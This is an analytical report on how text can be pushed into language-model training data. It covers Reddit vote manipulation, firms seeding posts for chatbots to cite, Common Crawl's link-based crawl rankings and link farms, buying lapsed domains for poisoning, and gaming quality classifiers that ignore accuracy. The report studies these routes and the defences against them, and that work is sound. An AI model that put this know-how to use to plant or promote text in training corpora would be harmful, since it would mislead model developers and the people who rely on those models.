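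Reddit checks accounts for suspicious signals from the moment someone creates them, and asks for verification when an account looks automated. It also uses language models to look for coordinated behaviour that older systems missed. In April 2026 it said it was removing 100,000 automated accounts a day. These claims come from Reddit itself, which has a commercial interest in them because, as PPC Land points out, its pitch to advertisers depends on its users being real people with real opinions.

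Nobody outside Reddit knows what share of fake votes it catches, so the number removed is a poor guide to the number that remain. If Reddit catches 99% of fake votes, two million removals a day imply about 20,000 missed votes a day. At 90% the figure is about 220,000, and at 50% it is two million. Even 20,000 votes could lift 10,000 links a day from one point to three. Most fake votes probably serve other purposes, such as pushing one post to the top of a page, so this calculation gives an upper limit on the damage to a WebText-style rule, not an estimate.

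A rise in removals would be just as hard to interpret. Reddit caught about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026 and attributed the growth in that number to better tools rather than a meaningful increase in spam, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. Social Media Today interprets Reddit's figure of 23 million blocked spam views a day as a significant increase in inauthentic activity. Outlets also disagree on the baseline for Reddit's claim that users' exposure to spam fell 20%. The Star compares it with a year earlier, while Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* compares it with the previous three months.

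Small campaigns are probably the hardest to catch. Five hundred accounts that repeatedly vote together leave a pattern, but two friends who upvote an article look like two readers who enjoyed it. If so, platform enforcement works better against the large blocks of votes needed to move a ranking than against the few votes needed to cross a low threshold.

Volunteer moderators can't easily detect vote manipulation because Reddit does not show them who voted for what. They made more than 52% of post and comment removals in the second half of 2025, but what they can judge is whether a post breaks their community's rules, and an accurate, relevant article usually doesn't.

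Hidden profiles have made it harder for Reddit moderators to spot coordinated accounts. PPC Land reported in August 2025 that bot farms were using a new privacy setting to hide the posting histories moderators had relied on. Reddit's automated systems can still see those histories.

None of these defences tests whether a text is true. Reddit looks for fake accounts and coordinated votes, so a covert campaign for an accurate article is about as likely to be detected as one for a false claim, though readers are less likely to report an accurate article.

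Reddit removes many fake votes after they are cast, so a developer who copies the scores before then keeps the inflated numbers for as long as the dataset is in use. A developer who waits several months gets scores that reflect Reddit's corrections. This year's improvements in detection do not correct the scores already used to build old link collections such as OpenWebText2.

### Marketing aimed at chatbots

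Companies have begun to seed Reddit with posts that they want chatbots to repeat. One marketer told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's posts within a day of their being posted, and that Reddit had since removed some of those. She kept publishing new material regularly so that chatbots would always have something to cite. Some of her clients had also become moderators of new subreddits on their niche topics. This weakens Reddit's moderation, because moderators do more than half of the removals.

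The moderators of r/Biohackers, a long-running forum on supplements and experimental drugs, announced in May 2026 that they would ban new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy because companies selling these products were using the forum to influence AI search engines. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, quotes them as saying that this, along with AI-written posts and a surge of interest in peptides, had put "serious pressure on content quality". The ban also excludes honest posts on those subjects, so a covert campaign can reduce the supply of genuine text even when moderators act against it.

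All of this concerns answers drawn from live search. A post that ChatGPT cites within a day of its creation cannot have reached the model through pretraining. Kumari's *Why AI-generated spam is becoming a bigger threat to online communities* likewise says such spam aims to influence what AI systems "retrieve and cite". The reports establish that firms have a motive to plant text on Reddit and that some of it gets through. They do not measure what a model learned from planted posts in training, or how much votes contributed to the citations.

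Reddit has licensing agreements with OpenAI and Google, and Kumari reports that these allow the companies to use Reddit content to improve their AI products. A post that attracts citations this month could therefore also end up in a later training corpus if it is still on the site when a developer copies it.

Removing a post after a week is too late to stop a chatbot from citing it, but soon enough to keep it out of a copy made months later. A campaign that constantly replaced its deleted posts would get around this, since some of them would be online whenever the developer made the copy. Whether licensees use karma to choose among posts is not public, so votes may or may not give these posts a further advantage.

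Developers without a licence have less access to Reddit than they had when OpenAI built WebText. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted in July 2024 that Reddit had used its robots.txt file to disallow all crawlers from the whole site since about 25 June. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that the company had scraped its content to train Claude, and in October it sued Perplexity and three other companies for allegedly circumventing its barriers.

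These restrictions cover Reddit's own pages, not the outside articles that its users link to. Common Crawl can still fetch those articles, but a crawler that obeys the restrictions can no longer collect Reddit users' votes on them. To repeat the WebText recipe with current votes, a developer would need Reddit's permission or another source of the scores. Older public collections contain only the votes recorded when they were made, so a campaign can't add to them now.

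## Links, popularity and the standing of a domain

Reddit can hide its votes from crawlers, but a crawler can see the links on any page it fetches. A link is also a kind of endorsement, since somebody chose to send readers to the linked page, and search engines have used links to rank pages since the 1990s. Common Crawl uses links to decide which sites to crawl and how many pages to take from each.

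### How links steer the crawl

Common Crawl has a record of far more addresses than it can fetch, and it has changed how it chooses among them. According to Nagel (2023), in *Common Crawl*, it used PageRank, the measure that made Google famous, until 2012. The search engine blekko then donated its rankings of 140 million sites, partly to help Common Crawl avoid spam and sites with excessive search engine optimisation (SEO). Since 2017 Common Crawl has used harmonic centrality, which measures how close a site is to the rest of the link graph.

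A link lets a crawler discover a site but doesn't guarantee a visit. *Common Crawl's First In-House Web Graph* (Nagel, 2017) describes a graph of hosts, which are single site names such as blog.example.org. A domain such as example.org can contain many hosts. Of the 385 million hosts in the graph, the crawler had visited 65 million in the previous three months and had found the other 320 million only through links.

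Common Crawl now builds each ranking from three monthly crawls and uses it to steer the next three. A domain's rank limits how many of its addresses the crawler may sample or fetch. In 2022 the limit was 35 million addresses for the top domains and 1,000 for domains that were new or ranked below 64 million. Limits in between were set on a logarithmic scale. If they followed a straight line with rank and limit both on logarithmic scales, a climb from rank 10 million to rank one million would raise a domain's limit from about 3,000 addresses to about 11,000.

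The method has changed little since then. In *URL seeds?*, Allison (2024) asked Common Crawl's mailing list how the crawler gets its starting addresses. Nagel replied that it takes a sample from each registered domain, and that harmonic centrality rank determines the sample's size.

These limits matter mainly to large sites. A group with 100 true articles on its own domain is well below even the lowest limit, so extra links would gain it little once the crawler knew the site. By the same rough calculation, a repository ranked around 10 million with 200,000 papers could have 1.5% of its collection fetched in one crawl, and better links would raise that share. Most sites, like the group's, are not held back by the limits. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) found that in a crawl from early 2024, Common Crawl had fetched nearly all the known pages of most hosts.

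A high rank doesn't guarantee many pages either. Common Crawl counted 274,000 pages from YouTube in its December 2025 crawl and 1.4 million from a Chinese wholesale marketplace. The organisation warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented because it obeys robots.txt and tries not to overload servers.

### Harmonic centrality and PageRank

The harmonic centrality of a site *v* is:

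**H(v) = Σ 1/d(u, v), summed over every other site u**

Here d(u, v) is the smallest number of links a reader must follow to get from *u* to *v*. A site that links directly to *v* adds 1, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no route to *v* adds nothing. Only routes that lead to *v* count. If outgoing routes counted instead, anyone could raise a site's score by linking from it to Wikipedia.

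PageRank imagines a reader who usually follows a random link and occasionally jumps to a random site. A site's score is the share of time this reader spends there:

**PR(v) = (1 − α)/N + α × Σ PR(u)/L(u), summed over the sites u that link to v**

N is the number of sites, L(u) is the number of sites that *u* links to, and α, usually 0.85, is the chance that the reader follows a link. The first term is the baseline score that every site gets, even with no incoming links. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* gives a simpler formula without the random jump, in which a site with no incoming links would have no score to pass on.

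The two measures can rank the same pair of sites in opposite orders. Suppose site A has one inbound link, from a hub that 1,000 other sites link to. Site B has 30 inbound links, each from a site that no other site links to. A's harmonic centrality is 1 for the hub plus 1/2 for each of the 1,000 sites that link to the hub, or 501. B's is 30.

PageRank also depends on how many sites the hub links to, because it divides the hub's score among them. Suppose each of the 1,000 sites linking to the hub, and each of the 30 sites linking to B, has only one outgoing link. If the baseline score is 1, the hub scores 1 + 0.85 × 1,000 = 851 and B scores 1 + 0.85 × 30 = 26.5.

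| Sites the hub links to | A's harmonic centrality | B's harmonic centrality | A's PageRank | B's PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 501 | 30 | 724 | 26.5 |
| 10 | 501 | 30 | 73 | 26.5 |
| 100 | 501 | 30 | 8.2 | 26.5 |
| 1,000 | 501 | 30 | 1.7 | 26.5 |

Once the hub links to 29 sites, B has the higher PageRank. A's harmonic centrality stays at 501 no matter how many sites the hub links to. An entry in a directory that lists thousands of sites therefore adds very little to a site's PageRank, but it adds as much to the site's harmonic centrality as it would if the directory listed nothing else.

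The difference also appears in real rankings. In Nagel's list of American universities, Stanford ranks 78th among all domains by harmonic centrality and 337th by PageRank, while Brigham Young University ranks 394th and 2,736th on the same measures.

### Link farms and the defences against them

A link farm is a set of sites built to link to a target. It can inflate both measures in the toy graph, where a farm of 1,000 sites would raise B's harmonic centrality from 30 to 1,030 and its PageRank from 26.5 to about 877.

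Search engines faced link farms long before anyone trained a language model on the web. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (2004), Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed that people inspect a small set of sites and assign initial trust only to the good ones. Trust then flows along links as PageRank does, weakening at each step. The method relies on good sites seldom linking to spam, so little trust reaches a farm however many links it contains. They reported that fewer than 200 trusted sites were enough to filter spam out of a significant part of the web.

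The same researchers and Berkhin turned the idea into a detector in *Link Spam Detection Based on Mass Estimation* (2006). They computed PageRank twice, once normally and once with the random jumps landing only on known good sites. The difference between a site's two scores is its estimated spam mass, the part of its PageRank that doesn't come from the known good sites. On a graph of hosts from Yahoo, they found tens of thousands of sites with heavy support from link spam.

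Anti-TrustRank works in the opposite direction, spreading distrust from known spam back to the sites that link to it. Common Crawl has software that can compute both scores, but Nagel found them hard to use in practice. He explained in a reply to Bertasi (2025), in *Page Rank in 2025*, that both need very clean lists of good or bad sites. Large, respectable domains may contain links to spam, and spam sites disappear so quickly that last month's list no longer works.

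Like Reddit's checks on votes, these methods don't assess whether a text is accurate. They could also penalise honest new sites, because a site gets little trust until a trusted site links to it.

### Does harmonic centrality resist spam?

Common Crawl states that harmonic centrality is harder to game than PageRank, but gives no measurement. A simple calculation offers the claim some support. In the autumn 2017 graph, 31 million domains formed a core in which each could reach every other by following links. A site four links away from all of them would have a harmonic centrality of about 7.75 million. A farm of 1,000 domains would add 1,000 to that, an increase of 0.013%. Under PageRank, the same farm would add at least about 127 times the average site's score (850 × 0.15). However, harmonic centrality scores may be so close together that even a small increase moves a site up many places.

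Common Crawl makes link farming harder still by setting budgets per registered domain, so a million free subdomains of one domain count as one. It also reads links only from pages it has fetched, so a farm has no effect until the crawler has fetched its pages.

But the same arithmetic shows that harmonic centrality is easy to game with one good link, even though it is hard to game with many poor ones. Suppose a site has no inbound links until a member of the core, three links away from the other members, links to it. The site is now about four links away from 31 million domains, so its score rises from zero to about 7.75 million. Because harmonic centrality doesn't divide a hub's score among the sites it links to, a well-connected site could sell a thousand such links and give every buyer the same benefit.

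The best available data come from a spam outbreak. Nagel (2017), in *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs Aug/Sept/Oct 2017*, identified 300,000 spam domains containing 2.25 billion of the graph's 5.1 billion hosts (44%). Those domains supplied only 56 million of the 3.6 billion pages in the October crawl (1.6%).

The result looks less favourable when counted by domain, because the crawler took about 800 pages from each of the 70,000 spam domains it visited, nearly six times the average of about 140 for all crawled domains. Common Crawl also never ran the same crawl with PageRank, so the data can't show which measure would have admitted more spam.

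Common Crawl responded by penalising the domains it had identified and limiting how many subdomains it crawls per domain. In 2022 the limit was six for the lowest-ranked domains. It also looks for domains with a low rank but many subdomains or outgoing links. The top result in a 2021 list had nearly a million subdomains but ranked about 34 millionth. The blogging service Blogspot, with about five times as many, ranked 24th. The top result's low rank despite its size fits the claim that harmonic centrality resists spam, but the search covers only low-ranked domains, so it would miss any spam that had reached a high rank.

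Ten accurate websites with a few dozen links between them would not match the pattern of these clusters, nor would an article that a university page links to because someone asked. The spam data therefore provide little evidence about small campaigns for genuine text.

### Search marketers and the crawl ranking

Search marketers have started to follow these rankings. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026), published on Common Crawl's own blog in January, describes an SEO consultant's free tool that shows the rank history of about 18 million domains. Marketers use it to compare clients with competitors and to judge which sites are worth a link. In March Common Crawl added its own lookup tool, which covers only the top 1,000 domains (*Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade*, Common Crawl, 2026).

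According to Burns, marketers reason that domains with higher harmonic centrality are crawled more often, so they appear more often in the monthly archives and have a greater presence in training data. Nagel's slides document a version of the first step, in which a domain's rank determines how many of its addresses the crawler may take. A better rank may change nothing for a small site that is already below the limit. The later steps depend on how each developer deduplicates and filters the archive.

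Nobody has documented whether a domain's rank goes on to affect what models output about it. Burns notes that top-ranked domains such as Facebook, YouTube and Wikipedia are also among the ones chatbots cite most. He thinks the main reason is most likely that these sites have genuine authority, and that their heavy presence in training data may only contribute. Live search is a strong rival explanation. In a preliminary marketing study he reports, Google's first result had a 46–48% chance of being cited by a chatbot, compared with 19–20% for the tenth. Well-linked sites tend to rank high in search, so chatbots would cite them often even if training data had no influence.

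These ranks usually change little. Ostendorff compared hosts' ranks in releases up to 15 months apart and found correlations between 0.85 and 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. These figures average over many hosts, so they don't rule out a sharp rise for a single site that gains one good link.

### Does centrality find good text?

Links would be a reasonable guide for a crawler if well-linked sites had better text. To test this, Ostendorff, who works at Common Crawl, scored three million pages from about 530,000 hosts with ten classifiers that developers use to select training text. He then simulated a crawler that could fetch only a tenth of the pages. When it visited hosts in order of harmonic centrality, a link-based measure, it collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as when it visited them at random, depending on the classifier. A crawler given each host's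 share of high-scoring pages in advance would have collected 4 to 8 times as many.

Language partly explains this weak result. The DCLM classifier, trained on English examples, gives a typical non-English host a score of 0.29 and a typical English host 0.0005. Centrality also varies with language, so its correlation with the classifier's score is slightly negative across all hosts but slightly positive among English hosts alone. Ordering by centrality roughly halved the number of top-level domains (endings such as .uk or .org) in the simulated crawl.

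In the real crawl, too, how fully Common Crawl had crawled a host was barely correlated with how many of its pages passed a strict quality filter (−0.08 across 5.7 million hosts). Ostendorff estimates that the crawler had discovered but did not fetch 58 million good pages, half of them on hosts where it had fetched less than a fifth of the discovered pages. The estimate assumes that unfetched pages are as good as the fetched pages on the same host. National and regional news sites and scholarly repositories were prominent among the hosts he could classify.

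These results apply to true text better than the spam data do, because they concern ordinary pages that nobody planted. "Good" here still means that a classifier gave the page a high score, which a false page can also get. Even so, given these results, a curator can't assume that a link campaign for a scholarly repository lowers the quality of the crawl. The campaign might bring in some of the good pages that the current policy misses.

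### Links as a selection rule after the crawl

Developers could also use links to choose among pages already in the archive. The DCLM team tried this by dividing documents into five groups by PageRank. Ostendorff reports that none of the groups made better training data than a random sample. He suggests that mixing sites from all top-level domains may have hidden a useful signal, since PageRank and quality rise together within a single top-level domain.

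Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, got better results from the graph by combining equal amounts of text from highly central and very peripheral hosts. Their method, WebGraphMix, scores hosts by betweenness centrality, which measures how often a host lies on the shortest route between two others. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens and tested them on 23 tasks.

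| Selection method | Average on all tasks (%) | Science and factual knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sample | 39.8 | 34.2 |
| Highest PageRank (approximated) | 39.6 | 34.8 |
| Equal mix of central and peripheral hosts | 41.4 | 35.4 |
| Quality classifier alone | 42.3 | 38.9 |
| Equal mix plus quality classifier | 43.8 | 39.7 |

Peripheral hosts seem to contain facts that central ones lack. Compared with random sampling, choosing only the least central hosts raised the knowledge score by 1.2 points, while choosing only the most central lowered it by 0.3.

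The evidence for the method is uneven. Badoni and colleagues compared several mixtures on the same tasks and the equal mix did best, so its lead over random sampling may be partly luck. With models of about 400 million parameters, the best mixture gained only 0.1 points. The evidence for adding centrality to a quality classifier is stronger, since all 18 combinations they reported at the larger size beat the classifier alone.

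If developers selected pages by PageRank, promoters would want links from important sites that link to few others. If developers instead used an equal mix of central and peripheral hosts, a host with hardly any links would already qualify for the peripheral half, provided it appeared in the graph. Gaining a few links could push it into the neglected middle. Owners also have more control over betweenness than over PageRank. A host with no outgoing links can't lie on a route between other sites, so an owner could move a host to the bottom of the betweenness ranking by removing its outgoing links.

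A small site with accurate, specialised text would benefit from such a rule without any campaign. A promoter who spread mediocre articles over many obscure hosts would benefit too, unless the developer also used a quality classifier. The promoter would then have to raise the articles' classifier scores as well, whether the hosts ranked high or low.

### Crawling by quality score

Another approach uses links only to find pages, not to judge their worth. Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *CRAW4LLM*, simulated such a crawler on a collection of 900 million English pages. The crawler starts from 10,000 random addresses and follows their links. It fetches every newly found page, scores it with the DCLM classifier, and adds it to a queue. It then takes the highest-scoring pages from the queue first and follows their links to find more.

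Yu and colleagues trained small models on 20 million pages from each crawler and compared them with a model trained on pages drawn from the best tenth of the collection. The model trained on their crawler's pages reached 95.3% of that model's performance, compared with 78.1% for a random crawler and 69.5% for one that preferred pages with many incoming links. They estimate that the link-based crawler would have to collect nearly five times as many pages to catch up. The saving is smaller when we count every page their crawler had to fetch for scoring, but it still handled about half as many pages as the link-based crawler would need.

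The crawler in that comparison used counts of incoming links, not harmonic centrality, so the experiment did not directly test Common Crawl's policy. The classifier used to judge the crawlers also guided the winning one, although the trained models' test results provide a partly independent check.

Ostendorff proposes a less resource-intensive alternative that samples three pages from each host, scores them, and then crawls the best-scoring hosts in full. In his simulations this collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as crawling all hosts to the same shallow depth, though the advantage fell to 1.7 times as the budget grew. He has not tried it on the live web or trained a model on the results.

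Either system would make organised linking less useful. Under Craw4LLM, a page needs one link from a page the crawler has already visited, and after that its own text determines its priority. Good pages tend to link to other good pages, so the best place for that link would be a page that scores well. A promoter would spend less on links and more on writing, or on imitating the kind of text the classifier scores highly.

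Under Ostendorff's policy, a promoter would care about the average quality of a whole host. Three sampled pages predict the rest of a host only moderately well (a correlation of 0.53), so some good hosts would be passed over by chance. A group with 100 excellent articles would do better to put them on their own host than to mix them with thousands of thin pages.

### Blocklists and trusted sources

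Some pipelines also assess a page by its domain alone. Ostendorff notes that the learned classifiers in common use take only a page's text as input. The only production signals that come close to using the link graph are domain blocklists sorted by category and collections that start from links on social sites, such as OpenWebText.

Blocklists remove few pages compared with other filters, but they exclude every page from a listed domain, no matter how often the crawler captures those pages or how well they would score.

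A blocklist excludes web addresses rather than particular texts. A determined promoter can therefore move an article from a listed domain to an unlisted one, where it has the ordinary chance of inclusion, while an honest publisher may never learn that their site is listed. A site's opponents would also have a reason to get it listed. There seems to be no published measurement of how often promoters move articles or opponents get sites listed.

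A list of trusted sources gives approved domains an advantage. TrustRank begins with such a list, and a classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites relies on one indirectly. Ostendorff cites CrediBench, a 2025 project that trained a neural network on a 45-million-site part of Common Crawl's graph to predict the credibility of sources. If curators adopted such predictions, promoters would want their sites connected to credible ones, and a link from a recognised newspaper would help them more than many links from unknown blogs.

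Trusted lists have to be short enough for people to check, which favours established publishers. A patient group's accurate website may be left off because nobody has reviewed it. Well-established domains are also not always truthful. Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl, for example, collected about 101,000 pages from the website of RIA, Russia's state news agency.

### Borrowing a host's standing

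When a curator scores hosts, each page gets the score of the host it appears on. WebGraphMix, for example, gives every document its host's centrality, regardless of the quality of the document itself.

A host's score partly predicts the scores of its pages. Ostendorff found that between 43% and 62% of the variation in page scores, depending on the classifier, was between hosts. The rest was between pages on the same host, which a host-level score ignores. That gives promoters a reason to place articles on sites that already have a good reputation, for example as guest posts or on hosted pages.

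Common Crawl counts all Blogspot blogs as parts of one domain, so a new blog there belongs to a domain that ranked 24th in 2021. The same blog on a newly registered domain would start in the group with the lowest limit.

The advantage is smaller than it appears, because millions of blogs share the domain's budget. Common Crawl's 2021 graph listed 5.2 million Blogspot subdomains, and its December 2025 crawl captured pages from about 244,000 Blogspot hosts. If the total has not changed much, a given blog had roughly a 5% chance of appearing in that crawl, and those that appeared contributed about 80 pages each. A true article might be more likely to enter the archive if it is published on its own small domain that the crawler has already found.

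### Lapsed domains

Promoters can also buy a domain's standing. When an owner stops paying for a domain, anyone may register it, and links from other websites still point to it. A buyer can then publish on a site that universities and newspapers appear to recommend, although they linked to it for what the previous owner published.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues measured the cost of buying lapsed domains that supply training data. They studied collections of captioned images distributed as lists of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the pictures. If a domain on the list has lapsed, its new owner decides what later downloaders receive. The researchers calculated that in 2022, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is at least 40,000 images.

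Those figures don't transfer directly to text corpora. FineWeb and Dolma 3 contain the text itself, so someone who buys a domain today can't change the pages already in them. But the buyer can influence future crawls. Hosts' ranks change slowly and each ranking steers three more crawls, so a lapsed domain could keep much of its old crawl budget for months after someone new buys it.

In March 2024, Google added the abuse of expired domains to its spam policies, which makes the practice riskier for anyone who also wants search traffic. Meanwhile, link data have made valuable domains easier to find. In December 2025, Bertasi told Common Crawl's mailing list about a side project that looked for expired domains worth buying, and shared its datasets. He had built his own link graph without knowing that Common Crawl publishes one.

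Buying a domain for its standing works the same way whether the text placed on it is true or false. If a group bought the lapsed domain of a medical charity and filled it with accurate articles, those articles would get the crawl budget that the charity had earned, but readers and curators who relied on the old name would be misled about who published them. The extra crawl budget would probably matter little for a site of 100 articles, which would fit within the lowest limit anyway. The purchase would help the group more if a developer scored whole hosts or kept a list of trusted domains, because the charity's score or listing would then cover the new articles too.

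## Learned quality classifiers

Most quality classifiers score only a page's text, so a group that wants its articles to score higher has to change their wording or layout.

### How developers build a classifier

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Collect a small set of documents that the developer considers good, and draw an equal number of ordinary pages at random from the crawl.
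2. Turn each document into a list of numbers that summarises its text, called an embedding. Nait Saada and colleagues used a small language model that produces 384 numbers per document.
3. Fit a simple statistical model that uses those numbers to tell the good examples from the ordinary pages. It gives any new document a score between 0 and 1.
4. Score a sample of the crawl to find out how high a score must be to fall in, say, the top tenth.
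5. Score every page and keep those above that level.

At no step does anyone check a claim. The score of a document *x* only estimates how likely it is to have come from the good set. For a perfect classifier it would be:

**s(x) = G(x) / (G(x) + W(x))**

G(x) is how common documents like *x* are among the good examples, and W(x) is how common they are on the ordinary web. Suppose news reports make up 4% of both the good examples and the web. They score 0.5. If worked physics problems make up 1% of the good examples but only 0.1% of the web, they score 0.91, even though the good examples include fewer of them than news reports. A page therefore gains as much from being unlike the ordinary web as from being like the good examples.

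Some developers use ratings instead of a ready-made set of good documents. Running a large language model over a whole crawl would cost too much, so they have it rate a few hundred thousand pages and train a smaller model to predict those ratings. The smaller model then scores the rest of the crawl.

### The main designs

| Filter | Standard of quality | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Likeness to Reddit-endorsed links, Wikipedia and books | A random draw that favours high scores |
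| LLaMA (2023) | Likeness to pages that Wikipedia cites | Likely references |
| DCLM (2024) | Likeness to instruction data and Reddit explanations | Top 10% |
| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | Educational value from 0 to 5, as rated by a language model | Scores that round to 3 or more |
| Dolma 3 (2025) | Likeness to chosen examples, ranked within each of 24 topics | Top 60% of each topic, with up to seven copies |
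| Beam (2026) | Keep-or-drop verdicts from a language model | Top nine of 20 tiers, with up to about two copies |

For DCLM, Li and colleagues used fastText, a very fast type of classifier. Their version uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, yet it beat more elaborate filters. Models with 1.4 billion parameters averaged 30.2 on tests when trained on the text it selected, compared with 28.6 when a language model judged each document directly and 27.5 with no quality classifier. Stricter filtering also raised the scores of seven-billion-parameter models, which averaged 38.7 with the top 20% of documents, 39.8 with the top 15% and 41.0 with the top 10%.

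Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, rate 460,000 pages for educational value. They trained FineWeb-Edu's classifier, a small model, on 410,000 of these ratings and tested it on the rest. At the cut-off of 3, its decisions matched Llama's fairly well, with an F1 score of 82% (a measure that penalises both wrongly kept and wrongly dropped pages). They round the classifier's scores to whole numbers before applying the cut-off, so a page needs only about 2.5 to pass. Filtering raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

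Corpus builders choose the cut-off separately from the classifier, so a page with the same score can get into one corpus and be left out of another. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes an earlier model family from the Allen Institute for AI, reports trying both of these classifiers on web text for a late stage of training. The FineWeb-Edu classifier kept 5.8% of that text at a cut-off of 3 and 20.3% at a cut-off of 2. The DCLM classifier kept 65.6% at a much looser setting than its makers chose.

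Dolma 3's ranking within topics helps subjects whose pages tend to score low. A knitting page that outscores 70% of hobby pages but only 35% of all pages gets in, whereas dropping the bottom 40% of the whole crawl would exclude it. The topic label therefore also affects whether a page gets in. Ettinger and colleagues assign it with a fastText model, which needs less compute than the 140-million-parameter topic classifier it replaces. In principle, a promoter could reword a page that fits two topics so that the model assigns it to the one whose pages score lower.

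Beam's design is the most recent. Reflection had a language model judge whether several hundred thousand pages were worth keeping, then trained a small classifier on the judgments. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection separated mathematics, code and science from general English text early on, because a standard set of rule-based filters would have removed 80–88% of the tokens it eventually kept in those fields. The mathematics pages did not go through a quality classifier.

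Reflection also compared the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers with its own. The table shows the chance that each classifier scores a page labelled good above a page labelled bad. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Test pages | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sample of web pages | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Hand-picked difficult pages | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

Beam's classifier learned from the same judge that labelled the natural sample, so part of its lead there is built in. Training results provide more independent support. A model trained on Beam's ranking needed about a quarter less computing than one trained on DCLM's to reach the same performance on general web text. The low figures for the other two classifiers also show that there is little agreement about what counts as quality. A group that tuned its articles to one public classifier could not assume that another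 developer's classifier would favour them.

Each classifier trained on another model's ratings can add errors of its own. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish filter in which a language model rated about 6,000 pages, a mid-sized model learned from the ratings, and a fastText model learned from about 480,000 of the mid-sized model's decisions. The last step made scoring about 90 times faster. The fastText model agreed with the mid-sized model on 94.4% of new pages, but the mid-sized model had matched the language model's exact rating only 70.7% of the time.

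### A random draw and a hard cut-off

Most of these filters always treat the same score the same way. GPT-3's did not. For each page, OpenAI drew a random number from a Pareto distribution with shape 9, which gives mostly small numbers and occasionally a large one. It kept the page if the number exceeded one minus the page's score. A draw of this kind exceeds a value *x* with probability (1 + x)^−9, so for a page with score *s*:

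**chance of being kept = (2 − s)^−9**

The table compares this rule with a hard cut-off at an invented level of 0.8.

| Score | Expected from 100 pages, GPT-3's rule | From 100 pages, cut-off at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 28 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 42 | 100 |

Under GPT-3's rule, any rise in a page's score increases its chance of being kept. A rise of 0.1 multiplies that chance by between 1.6 and 2.4, depending on the starting score. With the hard cut-off, raising the score from 0.5 to 0.6 makes no difference, but raising it from 0.75 to 0.85 takes the chance from zero to certainty. A promoter's best targets under the cut-off are therefore articles that just miss it. A promoter who can run the classifier can also tell when an article has passed and needs no more editing.

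The random rule helps honest text that resembles none of the good examples, because a few such pages always get through. The survey *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023) describes similar sampling in other early models and explains it as a way to limit the classifier's biases.

A strict cut-off also increases the share of whatever passes it. If a developer keeps the top 10% of a pool, text that always passes has ten times as large a share of the result as it had of the pool. *Gaperon* reports that the DCLM classifier ranked every question from MMLU and GSM8K, two common tests for language models, in the top 5%. Keeping only that 5% would multiply the share of any leaked test questions by about 20. The questions, which nobody wrote to beat a filter, probably score well because they share the question-and-answer form of the classifier's good examples.

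Less selective designs give top-scoring pages a smaller advantage. Beam's developers kept 45% of the web text they scored and used it 1.5 times on average, or about 0.7 copies per page scored. The best pages got about two copies, roughly three times that average.

### What the scores reward

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from OpenAI's description. Their version correctly distinguished examples of good text from ordinary web pages about 92% of the time. They then ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers to see whose writing it scored highest.

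Topic affected scores most. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. An article twice as long scored 9 points higher, and one that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower.

The writers' circumstances had smaller effects. Scores rose by about one point with each 14-point increase in the urban share of a county's population, each 17-point increase in the share of local adults with degrees, or each doubling of local house prices. The school and area characteristics combined explained only 14% of the variation between newspapers. But these characteristics tend to occur together, so Gururangan and colleagues conclude that their effects add up to large differences between rich, urban, well-educated places and poor, rural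 ones.

They also tested whether the scores were related to truth. They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable, and found no significant difference in scores. With so many articles, a large difference would have shown up. But the ratings apply to whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet can publish accurate articles, so the test can't rule out a weak preference for truth.

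The classifier's scores also matched other human standards poorly. Across 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the examiners' marks correlated only weakly with the classifier's scores (0.12). The exam question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored about 69 points higher than essays on whether to travel in a group, which tended to describe personal experience. Among books that had won Pulitzer Prizes, poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction.

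These results come from a reconstruction of a 2020 filter, but newer filters have the same weakness. Changing "reduces" to "increases" in "the drug reduces deaths" reverses the claim but is unlikely to change a long article's DCLM score much.

Llama 3 rated pages for FineWeb-Edu using a written rubric that awards points for relevance to school subjects, coherence, clear writing and usefulness in teaching, but not for accuracy. Llama 3 might still have given lower ratings to pages with glaring errors, but the small model trained to predict its ratings has far less of the knowledge needed to detect them.

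Penedo and colleagues prompted Llama to focus on school-level knowledge because they did not want it to favour highly technical pages. For a group promoting research on a neglected disease, a simple explainer may therefore pass while the research papers behind it fail. The classifier also changed the balance of subjects, giving FineWeb-Edu a larger share of text than FineWeb about education, history and politics, and a smaller share about business, law, entertainment and travel.

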